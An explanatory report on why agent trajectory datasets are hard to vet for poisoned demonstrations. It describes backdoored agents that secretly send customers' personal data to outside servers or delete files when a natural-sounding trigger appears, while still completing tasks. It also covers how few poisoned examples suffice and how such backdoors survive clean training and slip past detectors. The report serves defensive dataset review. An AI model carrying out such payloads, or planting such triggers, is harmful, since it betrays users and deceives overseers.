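# Why agent trajectory datasets are hard to vet for poisoned demonstrations

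## What a trajectory records and where poison can sit in it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as looking up an order in a shop's database, clicking through a website or running commands on a computer. The websites, tools, files and accounts it acts on make up its environment. Developers often train a model to do this kind of work on recordings of an agent that already does it well. Each recording is called a trajectory, or trace. Research groups and companies collect trajectories by the tens of thousands, buy them from vendors and download them from public repositories.

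An attacker who gets a few bad recordings into such a dataset can train the agent to misbehave when a chosen cue appears and work normally otherwise. Anyone vetting the dataset has to find those recordings in material that is long, technical and mostly machine-written. What a bad recording looks like depends on how trajectories are built and how a model learns from them.

### Observations and actions

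An agent works in a loop. The environment shows it something, such as the text of a web page or the output of a tool, and this is an observation. The model responds with an action. That can be a click, a message to the user, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The surrounding software executes the action, the environment returns a new observation, and the loop goes on until the task ends. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the record of one run as a sequence of pairs:

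(o1, a1), (o2, a2), ..., (oT, aT)

Here o1 is the first observation, a1 is the action the agent took in response, and T is the number of steps, each step being one such pair. This notation is simplified, because an agent acts on more than the latest observation. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula in which each new action depends on the user's request and on all the earlier observations, actions and "thoughts". Thoughts are passages of reasoning that many agents write before they act, and they are recorded too.

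Much of what a trajectory records is routine. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes training examples for a web-browsing agent. Each contains a system prompt that sets out the agent's role, a message with the task and the current page's address and content, and a reply with the agent's reasoning and one action. The page content is an accessibility tree, a text outline of the kind screen readers use. In one set of 16,353 examples, clicks and form-filling made up nearly nine in ten actions.

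Some trajectories are easy to follow. *ACC* (Su, Fang et al., 2026) prints an abridged one in which a search agent gets a question about a song, runs three searches, opens one page after each and then answers. Others are very long. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) describes 1,170 trajectories of an agent researching scientific ideas. The median one has 134 messages and 73,305 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, about the length of a short novel.

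### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the output developers want. For agents, these examples are trajectories. The model that produced them, called the teacher, is usually stronger than the model being trained, called the student. At each step, the student receives the trajectory so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make the tokens the teacher wrote more probable. After many trajectories, the student tends to act as the teacher did in similar situations.

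The loss, or measure of error, falls as the student copies the recorded actions more closely. No part of this procedure checks whether those actions were wise, permitted, or in the user's interest. If a recorded action forwards a customer's details to a stranger, the student learns to do that just as well as it learns to process a refund.

A poisoned demonstration is a trajectory, or a single step in one, that teaches the student a behavior chosen by an attacker. It links a trigger, the cue in the agent's input, to a payload, the harmful action that the cue is meant to set off. Boisvert and colleagues describe the trained result as a policy with two branches, a policy being the rule that turns an observation into an action:

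- if the trigger is in the observation, the agent follows the attacker's policy;
- otherwise, it follows the normal policy.

In the dataset, this requires only steps where the harmful action follows an observation containing the trigger. These steps can be few, and the rest of each trajectory can be good work.

### Loss masking

A trajectory mixes text from several writers. The agent wrote the reasoning and the actions, while the user and the environment supplied almost everything else. The student only has to learn to produce the agent's part, so developers apply a loss mask and count errors on that part alone:

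loss = − Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i), summed over the tokens i that the agent wrote

Web pages, tool outputs, instructions and user messages stay among "all tokens before i", so the student receives them as context, but the sum does not include them as targets. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as training the model to reproduce each assistant turn given everything before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, explains that environment text is excluded as a target because a model trained to predict it learns to hallucinate it, which for an agent means inventing a tool's output.

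The convention is widespread. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies it to 30,395 tool-use trajectories, and *Motif 3* (2026), a model's technical report, does the same for its agent data. One exception is *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), in which Zhang, Makhija and colleagues trained models on the observations as well and found that this helped in a later round of reinforcement learning. Both methods count every action toward the loss, including harmful ones, so knowing which one a developer will use does little to help a reviewer.

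The masked part of the file is large. Observations make up about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 terminal-command trajectories that Zhang and colleagues used. In Guo's dataset, tool outputs account for 76.5% of the characters, the agent's reasoning for 21.4%, and its messages to a reader for 0.1%. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in real user sessions with systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool observations also took up the largest share of the text and kept growing as the agent worked.

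A reviewer should not skip the masked text, because the student learns to act in response to it even though it never learns to write it. Su and colleagues trace how the training signal reaches a masked tool output, and find that it comes mainly along a short path from the very next action. The signal from the final answer has to pass back through many turns and arrives much weaker. They see this as a defect, because the student gets little practice at combining evidence from distant parts of a long run. A backdoor needs only the short path, since its cue can lie in one tool output and its harmful action can come directly afterwards.

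A poisoned demonstration can have its trigger in long observation text that a reviewer skims and its payload in a separate tool call that resembles hundreds of others. Someone who reads only the agent's turns will miss the trigger, and someone who searches only the observations will find a sentence that is harmless by itself.

### Where the poison can sit

Yang and colleagues gave an early classification of where poison can sit in a trajectory, using a shopping assistant as their main example. The trigger may be in the user's request, so that the agent searches only one brand whenever a customer asks for a certain kind of product. It may also be in an observation, so that the agent shops normally until that brand appears in the search results, then picks it without comparing the alternatives. Or the attacker may leave the final answer correct and corrupt only the intermediate steps, as with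 an agent that translates a text properly but always uses one particular translation service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, singles out this last form as especially hard to detect by inspecting outputs, because the output is correct.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) instead sorts attacks by the part of a running agent that they compromise, whether planning, memory or tools. The older classification is probably more useful to someone reviewing a data file, because the request, the observations and the intermediate actions are separate entries that they can check in turn.

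Whoever supplies a trajectory dataset can edit the tool outputs in it, since they are text like the rest of the file. Yang and colleagues treated observations as outside the attacker's direct reach because the environment supplies them, which is true for a live agent but not for a dataset. Boisvert and colleagues model an attacker who supplies the file and can edit it. An attacker without access to the file may still be able to poison a website that the teacher visits.

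The trigger can look ordinary too. Yang and colleagues point out that it can be a common phrase or an everyday goal, so ordinary users set it off without knowing. In tests on web data with 5% of the steps poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues found that a natural-sounding passage set off the payload 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Attackers therefore have good reason to write natural-sounding triggers, and a reviewer who looks for gibberish will mostly catch the less effective attempts.

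### A poisoned retail trajectory

Boisvert and colleagues print one poisoned trajectory from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests, here for a simulated online shop. The trajectory opens with the shop's policy, which includes a rule that the agent must establish who the customer is before doing anything else. A customer then asks whether the address on their account and orders is correct. The agent asks for an email address, the customer gives one, and the agent calls a lookup tool. Up to this point, the agent has done what the policy requires.

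The agent gets back a customer record in raw data format, with a name, a street address, the last four digits of a payment card and a list of order numbers. The trigger is a notice at the end of the record saying that the shop handles personal data in line with privacy law. It resembles the small print on any commercial form, and a reviewer who has already been through fifty such records will skim past it. Even a reviewer who reads it will find nothing to object to, because privacy notices belong near personal data.

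The agent's next action is the payload, a tool call that sends the customer's name, address, email, payment methods and order numbers to a web address. The agent then returns to its job, reports that the work is complete and asks whether there is anything else. The customer says thank you and leaves. A test that checked only whether the customer's request had been met would pass the trajectory.

An attentive reader might stop at the outgoing call. But the call is correctly formed and uses a tool the agent has, and sending data out is not suspicious in itself. Boisvert and colleagues chose it because deployed agents commonly have such tools for logging, ticketing or passing records to a customer database. If a shop logged every session with an outside contractor, its dataset would contain thousands of legitimate calls much like this one. To tell the difference, a reviewer has to know whether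 the policy asks for the transfer, whether the customer's request needed it, and who controls the receiving address. The policy and the request are near the top of the trace, but the trace doesn't record who owns the address, and the call as printed doesn't even show a destination. Boisvert and colleagues conclude more generally that an action is rarely malicious on its face, and that whether it is malicious usually depends on its role in the whole interaction.

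The printed trace does contain some cruder clues. The tool returns the record of a customer other than the one who asked, and the details the agent sends out do not match that record. The closing message confirms an exchange of jigsaw puzzles, although the question was about an address. Boisvert and colleagues shortened the trace for print, which may explain some of these mismatches, and the attack does not depend on any of them. Still, a reviewer can check whether names and requests stay consistent through a run, and a careless attacker might well make a mistake there.

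In the web-browsing version of the attack, the cue is harder to see because the added text sits in a page element that the browser doesn't display but the accessibility tree includes. A reviewer who opens the page to check what the agent saw will see an ordinary page. In the clean counterpart, the agent has the same goal and simply clicks on the product.

### How chat data differs

A typical chat example is a question and an answer. A reader who knows the subject, or can look it up, has most of what they need to judge it, because a false, abusive or dangerous answer is visible in the text. The example doesn't depend on the past state of an outside system, such as a shop's database.

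Chat data can still carry poison that no reader would spot. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on politically slanted economics questions with factually defensible answers that passed moderation. The model's views also shifted on criminal justice and the environment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher model can pass on a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through number sequences alone. One example in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, yet it belongs to a dataset that gives the trained model a hidden bias in favour of the United Kingdom.

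These results are a reason not to treat chat data as safe, but they involve a different kind of concealment. In all of them, each example is harmless alone, and the model acquires a harmful tendency from the whole set. In the retail trajectory, the theft is written out in full, but a reviewer may read the line where it happens and take it for routine. Nothing suggests that trajectories are immune to the subtler kind of poisoning, so a reviewer of agent data plausibly faces both. The stakes also differ because, as Syros and colleagues observe, a backdoored chat model produces bad text, whereas an agent's tool call runs on a real system, often with the user's own privileges.

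Length, dependence on an environment, uncontrolled sources and scale make trajectories even harder to vet than chat data. Length varies widely. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) reports an average of 46 turns for its own tool-use dialogues, against 18.5 for an older dataset, APIGEN-MT, and about 6 for another, Toucan. A person can read one of the shortest in a few minutes, while Guo's median trajectory would take most of a morning.

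Because an agent's steps depend on its environment, the evidence for or against a step is often outside the file. The trace may show an agent canceling an order because its status was "pending", but only the shop's database could confirm that status.

The sources are uncontrolled. The person who trains on the data often did not collect it, and the collector may not have known what was in the websites and tools the agent used.

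The corpus of Zhang and colleagues contains 0.71 billion tokens. The web dataset that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned has about 45,000 examples. Each example is a single step cut from a trajectory, so a reviewer who finds a harmful one sees it without most of the run that would explain it.

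## How much poison is enough, and why it must be found before training

A reviewer with 45,000 steps to check will probably miss some bad ones, which matters more the fewer an attacker needs. In experiments on trajectories, about a hundred poisoned examples have been enough to plant a backdoor. If it took thousands, even a fairly loose review would catch the attack.

### Thresholds in trajectory data

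Boisvert and colleagues used two datasets to look for the smallest amount of poison that works. For tool use, they ran Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, as the customer service agent in the τ-Bench shop. They ran it ten times on each of 500 tasks and kept 4,000 successful runs as examples, each a whole trajectory. For web browsing, they used a public collection of about 45,000 single steps. To poison it, they copied clean steps, added a trigger to the page in each copy, and replaced the agent's action with a call that sends the user's goal to an outside server.

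They then trained all the parameters of smaller models on these mixtures and tested the models on new tasks with the trigger present. The attack success rate is the share of these test runs in which the agent carries out the payload. The poison rate below is the number of poisoned examples as a percentage of the number of clean ones.

| Clean data | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
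|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tool-use trajectories | 40 trajectories | 1% | 0% |
| 4,000 tool-use trajectories | 80 trajectories | 2% | 1.02% |
| 4,000 tool-use trajectories | 100 trajectories | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| 45,000 web steps | 225 steps | 0.5% | above zero |
| 45,000 web steps | 454 steps | 1% | 99.1% |

In the tool-use tests, the attack almost never works with 80 poisoned trajectories but works about 97% of the time with 100. If an attacker plants 200 and a review removes half of them, the attack still almost always works, whereas removing 120 would nearly eliminate it. Removing some of the poison may therefore achieve nothing, and the reviewer can't tell whether the amount left is below the threshold.

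The threshold also depends on the size of the student model and the kind of trigger. With 200 poisoned trajectories (5%), a student of 7 billion parameters carried out the payload in 99.7% of runs, and students of 14 and 32 billion did the same, but one of 3 billion did so in only 47%. The random-looking string reached 8.4% with more than 2,000 poisoned web steps, about ten times the minimum for a natural-sounding passage. A reviewer usually doesn't know the trigger or every model that someone will train on the data.

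The largest amount of poison that Boisvert and colleagues report as having no effect on the tool-use students is 40 trajectories in 4,000. A sensible target for a dataset of that size is to leave no more than a few dozen poisoned trajectories, which means detecting a poison rate of about 1%. For web steps, the rate to detect is lower, below 0.5%. These rates also determine how large a random sample has to be.

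### Whether a larger dataset needs more poison

Both sets of figures come from a dataset of one fixed size, so they don't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. A larger dataset is harder to poison if the share matters, but easier if the number matters, because the same hundred bad trajectories make up a smaller part of what a reviewer has to search.

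Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the corpus had 250 of these documents, but not when it had 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, less than a twentieth of their share for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

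Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a trajectory reviewer's situation. Souly and colleagues trained a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share. With GPT-3.5-turbo and a backdoor that switches the answer into German, attack success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. They fitted a formula to the German results:

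attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks toward zero and the attack success rate approaches 1. By this formula, dataset size has very little influence, and an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this formula is a poor guide to anything far outside it.

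*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another attack, in which poisoned examples make the trained model leak private training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim extraction changed by only about one percentage point as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

The rule does not hold for every kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues used poisoned examples that each look harmless, and found that the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Diluting a suspect dataset with clean data may still not make it safe. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data, in tests with as few as 500 poisoned examples among 100,000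 clean ones. The result depended on the kind of clean data. The student model picked up a habit of answering in German when the clean examples included number sequences, but not at all when they were only general instructions.

None of these experiments trained an agent to take actions. Souly and colleagues leave backdoored agents to future work and consider it an open question whether more complex behavior takes more poisoned data to learn. Boisvert and colleagues say their minimum of 225 web steps echoes the near-constant number, but they did not test this, which would have required holding the amount of poison fixed while changing the amount of clean data.

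Their two datasets do not fit either rule very well. The web dataset has about eleven times as many examples, and its minimum is nearly three times as large by count but about a quarter as large by share. Repetition may explain part of this. The tool-use students were trained on their data up to five times and the web students up to twice, so 80 trajectories and 225 steps come to roughly 400 and 450 exposures. The similarity between those totals could easily be a coincidence, since a trajectory and a step are such different units.

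The near-constant number of poisoned examples has been measured for gibberish, language switching and refusals, but only extrapolated to tool calls. Reviewers should probably assume it holds for tool calls too, because that assumption makes their job harder. In a dataset of 50,000 trajectories, 100 poisoned ones would be 0.2%.

### Coding agents that reason

Syros and colleagues needed far more poison. They attacked the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which are reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they act. The clean data was about 2,400 trajectories in which a larger model from the same family solved coding tasks. They added poisoned trajectories equal to 25% and 50% of the clean total, or roughly 600 and 1,200. They also added a harmless counterpart without the trigger for each poisoned trajectory, which lowered the poisoned share of the whole mixture.

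On held-out tasks of the same kind as the training data, attack success was between 85.9% and 100% at both rates. Syros and colleagues then tested the agents on five public code repositories not used in training, with the trigger placed in a file or file name the agent would come across. There, average success for each combination of model and payload was between 32.7% and 63.4% at the lower poison rate, and between 84.1% and 94.8% at the higher one. Individual results varied widely around these averages. At 25%, the smaller model carried out one payload, deleting the user's working files, in every run in one repository and in none in another.

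In these poisoned trajectories, the agent mentions the trigger in its reasoning and says it will act on it. Syros and colleagues tested leaving those remarks out, using one of the payloads at the 50% poison rate. The attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger.

This is somewhat encouraging for a reviewer, because the version of the attack that transfers best also includes remarks that describe it in plain words. But even without the remarks, the larger model carried out the payload in 60.9% of familiar tasks. The poisoned retail trajectory that Boisvert and colleagues print contains no reasoning about its trigger.

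### Why the two studies differ

Some of the gap comes from differences in the tests. Boisvert and colleagues measured their thresholds on new tasks in the same shop that the student trained on. They also took students trained on retail data that was 5% poisoned and tested them on airline customer service. The 7-billion-parameter model still carried out the payload in 82% of runs, but the 3-billion-parameter model did so in 1%. At a 25% poison rate, the smaller model reached 37%, within the range that Syros and colleagues found on unfamiliar repositories.

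The kind of model may matter too. Syros and colleagues argue that modern reasoning models, which undergo extensive post-training, take more than a few poisoned trajectories to corrupt reliably. That is plausible, but neither group trained both kinds of model under the same conditions.

Another difference is how much of the model the training changes. Boisvert and colleagues updated every parameter. Syros and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original model and training a small set of added parameters. LoRA might need more examples to implant the same behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that BadAgent, an earlier attack on agents, used variants of LoRA and exceeded 85% attack success with no more than 500 malicious examples. That is a small number, but in the main experiments those examples made up half of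 the fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't show whether LoRA needs more examples than full fine-tuning.

The attackers also have different powers. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who trains a model and then publishes it. This attacker chooses the data, the training method and the poison rate, and has no reason to keep the rate low, because nobody else will review the dataset. The study has no results below a 25% poison rate, so it doesn't establish a minimum. Someone who slips trajectories into another developer's dataset has to avoid notice, so the thresholds from Boisvert and colleagues are a better guide to how much poison that person needs. It is unknown whether a hundred trajectories would be enough to backdoor a reasoning model.

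### Good scores from a poisoned model

A poisoned agent generally still does its job, so measuring task performance after training is unlikely to reveal poison that the review missed. In the tool-use tests, the 7-billion-parameter student completed 41.7% of tasks after training on clean data, 35.4% with a 5% poison rate and 39.1% with a 50% rate. Boisvert and colleagues describe the poisoned models as matching the clean ones, though the model at the 5% rate scored about six percentage points lower. A developer with a single dataset has no model trained on clean data for comparison, so they see task completion rise from 22.6% before training to 35.4% or more afterwards and conclude that the data is good.

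The coding agents lost some ability at first. The smaller model's score on a benchmark of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after the poisoned fine-tuning. Syros and colleagues then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning, and its score rose to 35.6%, higher than the original model's.

Checks on the trained model itself did not help much either. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector called Watch the Weights, which identifies how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters and raises an alarm when a task activates those changes in an unusual way. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so its alarms carried almost no information. This was partly because the examples used to define normal activity did not resemble the real tasks closely enough. A developer who doesn't know what tasks the agent will face in use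 would have the same problem.

### More training on clean data

Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took tool-use models that they had trained at a 50% poison rate and fine-tuned them on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, most of them general examples of tool calling. Attack success stayed above 90%. They also fine-tuned web models trained at a 25% poison rate, using the clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, and attack success stayed at 100%. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that BadAgent's success rate also generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning.

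This is unsurprising because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so none of them shows the agent a better response to it. Training can lower the loss without changing what the agent does when the trigger appears, and the backdoor fades only if weight updates made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

These were fairly gentle attempts, though. The models started with much more poison than an attack needs, and on the tool-use data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for the clean training was a tenth of the one used to implant the backdoor.

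Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with a chat model. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and continued with clean ones, and the attack success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. In another experiment, their backdoor made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, so they trained it on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. A developer would need to know the payload to use this remedy.

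*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning of backdoored tool-using agents can erase the backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it. It also notes that earlier evidence on fine-tuning as a defense is mixed. So clean training sometimes works, but the developer can't tell whether it has. All of these researchers measured attack success by presenting a trigger they had chosen themselves. A developer with a suspect dataset doesn't know the trigger, and without it, an agent that has lost its backdoor behaves just like one whose backdoor is dormant.

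### Reinforcement learning

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Boisvert and colleagues used a common method called GRPO. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the method rates each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

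Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The reward here was an outcome check, which tests only whether the agent completed the task. Boisvert and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter student poisoned at a 5% rate and trained it on 200 clean retail tasks. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

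None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the agent had no cue to carry out the payload, and there was no malicious behavior for training to penalize. Including the trigger would not have helped much. An attempt that sends off the customer's details and then finishes the job earns the same reward as one that only finishes the job, so the two have the same advantage. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that rewarding individual steps might work better, but they did not test it.

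A payload that ruins the task is easier to catch. When Boisvert and colleagues used a payload that sent the web agent to an attacker's website, rather than one that leaked data, attack success was 69% but task success was only 5%, because the agent abandoned its task. An outcome check would penalize that payload if the trigger appeared in training. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last will presumably choose a payload that doesn't disrupt the task.

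Syros and colleagues saw the same persistence from the attacker's side. Reinforcement learning repaired their smaller model's coding ability, but attack success rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%.

### Backdoors from pretraining

An agent can also have a backdoor from pretraining, before it is trained on any trajectories. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, training on which of two answers people prefer, and finally GRPO. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

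The largest agent finished with an attack success rate of 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path in the user's request, and 10.5% when it was a rare string in text attached to the request. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the payload appeared even once, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. The rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%, and these are the ones to compare with the 99.7% that Boisvert and colleagues report.

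The gap between the two success rates also shows that the rare-string backdoor worked unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of setting off the payload on each try, about 44% of prompts would have done so at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so most of the successes must have come from a small group of prompts.

In the largest model, clean supervised fine-tuning raised the file-path backdoor's 32-try rate from an average of 30.2% to 92.0%. The rate right after pretraining varied widely between training runs. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The clean examples taught it that format, which also gave it a way to carry out the payload.

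The attack's success depended on how the poison was written. In the successful version, ordinary-looking documents such as manuals and change logs stated as fact that the trigger goes with the command. Hu and colleagues also tried poison in the form of conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. With these conversations, the final 32-try rate was 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites an imitated response but leaves intact something the model has learned as a fact.

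The demonstrations that faded were in the pretraining data, and all of the agent's clean training came after them. Poisoned trajectories are also demonstrations, but they enter during fine-tuning, when much less training remains, so the fading is less reassuring for trajectory datasets.

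## Establishing where a third-party dataset came from

Someone who downloads a trajectory dataset usually knows who published it, but the publisher is only the last of many parties who had a chance to change the data. Some of the others may not know the dataset exists. A reviewer's first practical step is to list all of these parties. The list shows whose honesty and security the dataset depends on, though it won't reveal any poisoned demonstrations.

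Toucan, a public dataset of about 1.5 million tool-use trajectories, is a good first case because its makers documented it fairly well. *Toucan* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that consists mostly of language models calling tools that other people run.

| Party | What they could change | In Toucan |
|---|---|---|
| Task writers | The request that starts the run | Five open-source models |
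| Teacher model | The reasoning and actions that the student copies | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B |
| Agent software | The system prompt and the way a run is recorded | Qwen-agent and OpenAI-agent |
| Tool or website operators | Tool descriptions and tool outputs | The operators of 495 servers |
| Annotators | Quality scores | Kimi-K2 for tasks, GPT-OSS-120B for trajectories |
| Filterers | Which trajectories stay in | Xu and colleagues |
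| Hosting platform | The file that people download | Hugging Face |
| Mergers and converters | The format, labels and metadata of every record | Anyone who repackages the data |

Most of these parties are well-known models, software packages or organizations, and a reviewer can at least name them. The tool operators are harder to assess because there are hundreds of them.

### Toucan's tool operators

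The tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Xu and colleagues gathered the specifications of about 2,800 servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a public registry. They kept the 871 that they could reach over the internet and use without an API key or other credentials. They then ran test questions and dropped servers whose tools returned errors or didn't work properly, which left 495.

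These filters select servers that work, but a malicious server can work too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about credentials also excluded some of the best-known operators, such as Notion and GitHub. Of the 25 servers they present as representative, a few come from companies such as Cloudflare, but many of the code repositories seem to belong to individuals. Two have a link to Smithery but no repository listed. Even published code would be limited evidence, because a remote server's operator can run different code.

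An operator's text can enter a trajectory in several ways. The models that write the tasks read the server's descriptions of its tools, the system prompt lists those tools, and the tools' outputs become observations. In one trajectory that Xu and colleagues print, a user asks about a name registered on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent first calls a tool whose name suggests it unlocks the server's other functions, gets a long output, and only then looks up the name. The lookup result has a field for instructions, which is empty here. Honest operators apparently send instructions to agents, so a reviewer can't treat instructions in a tool output as proof of an attack.

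The dataset averages about 3,000 trajectories per server. Xu and colleagues trained their own models on a higher-scoring selection of 119,300. About 40,000 of those contain no tool calls, because they teach the agent to recognize when it lacks the right tool. The other 79,300 average about 160 per server. In the retail tests by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned trajectories among 4,000 were enough for a reliable backdoor. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the average operator's server appears in enough trajectories to plant a backdoor. Popular servers probably appear in many more, since Xu and colleagues used Smithery's usage figures to decide which servers to write tasks for. An operator would still have to get the teacher model to act on the planted content.

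Xu and colleagues used fixed rules to remove finished runs that failed to connect to a server, made no tool calls, got an error from a tool or contained local file paths. They then had GPT-OSS-120B score each trajectory for completeness (whether the agent did everything the user asked) and conciseness (whether it took no more steps than necessary). A needless call that leaks data might lower a trajectory's conciseness score, but none of these checks tests whether a call was safe or permitted. A low score also doesn't necessarily keep a trajectory out of the dataset. The sample record that Xu and colleagues print has a completeness score of 2 out of 5, and the agent in it used only a third of the required tools.

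Each record includes the conversation, the task, the tools the task was written around, the quality scores and the server's metadata. The dataset has no column for the time of the run, the server version or the teacher model, although the messages keep the teacher's chat format, which may reveal the model. All the data dates from June 2025. Suppose an operator later admitted that intruders had controlled their server for one week that month. A reviewer could find every trajectory that used the server but couldn't tell which ones came from that week, and would have to discard them all.

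Other datasets come with less information. Xu and colleagues list one collection of 310,051 tool-use trajectories, part of Nvidia's Nemotron data, for which the origin of the tool descriptions and outputs isn't public. The ToolACE dataset uses simulated tool outputs. Simulation makes the data less realistic but removes the outside operators, which may be a good trade for a developer who can't vet 495 of them.

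### The Agent Data Protocol

A merged dataset depends on everyone behind its sources and on whoever merged them. In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) propose a common format for trajectories. They converted 13 existing datasets into it and released the resulting dataset of about 1.3 million trajectories.

The 13 datasets were chosen to cover a wide range of tasks and formats. Each is listed with its size, its license, a link to the original, and whether its trajectories were written by people, generated by a model or recorded from a running agent. The link is the most useful item for a reviewer because it leads back to whatever records the original makers kept. The license only determines who may use the data and for what.

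The 13 sources overlap. One of them, AgentInstruct, is itself a mixture, and part of it draws on another source, Mind2Web, which is a collection of human web demonstrations. A reviewer who finds a problem in Mind2Web has to look for it in AgentInstruct too.

Conversion could also change the data. Song and colleagues, with outside contributors, wrote 4,892 lines of code to convert the 13 datasets, and a mistake or deliberate alteration in that code could affect any record. But the code is public, so a reviewer can run it on the original files and compare the output with the released dataset, which gives a more definite answer than most other checks on a dataset's origin.

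The common format keeps a good deal of evidence. It has fields for a web page's address, raw HTML, accessibility tree and screenshot, though not every source recorded all of these. A reviewer can search the raw HTML for text that was invisible on screen, like the trigger in the web attack by Boisvert and colleagues.

The format has no dedicated field for the time of a run, the version of a tool or the teacher model. A free-form metadata field could hold all three, but it is empty in the example that Song and colleagues print.

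That example also shows how conversion can change the apparent source of a passage. In the original file, a program's output appears in a message from the user. The common format correctly relabels it as coming from the environment. A further conversion, which prepares the data for training a particular agent, labels both the program's output and the person's request "human". A reviewer should therefore read trajectories in the common format, where the two are still separate, and go back to the originals when something looks odd.

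Song and colleagues' automated checks test whether tool calls are correctly formatted, whether at least 80% of them come with a written thought, and whether the conversation ends properly. They can't have enforced the 80% threshold strictly, because the figure is 42% for one source, SWE-Gym, and zero for another, Mind2Web. The poisoned retail trajectory would probably pass the other two checks, because it has a well-formed tool call and a polite ending.

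A source's size is a poor guide to how much attention it needs. Orca AgentInstruct, a synthetic dataset from Microsoft, supplies more than four-fifths of the trajectories. To keep it from dominating the rest, Song and colleagues gave each source a multiplier that sets how many examples they draw from it in each pass through the data. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned examples they would draw in one pass, on average, if a source contained 100 poisoned trajectories.

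| Source | Trajectories | Multiplier | Examples drawn | Appearances of 100 poisoned trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca AgentInstruct | 1,046,100 | 0.001 | about 1,050 | 0.1 |
| Synatra | 99,900 | 0.01 | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Go-Browse | 9,500 | 1 | 9,500 | 100 |
| SWE-Gym | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 300 |

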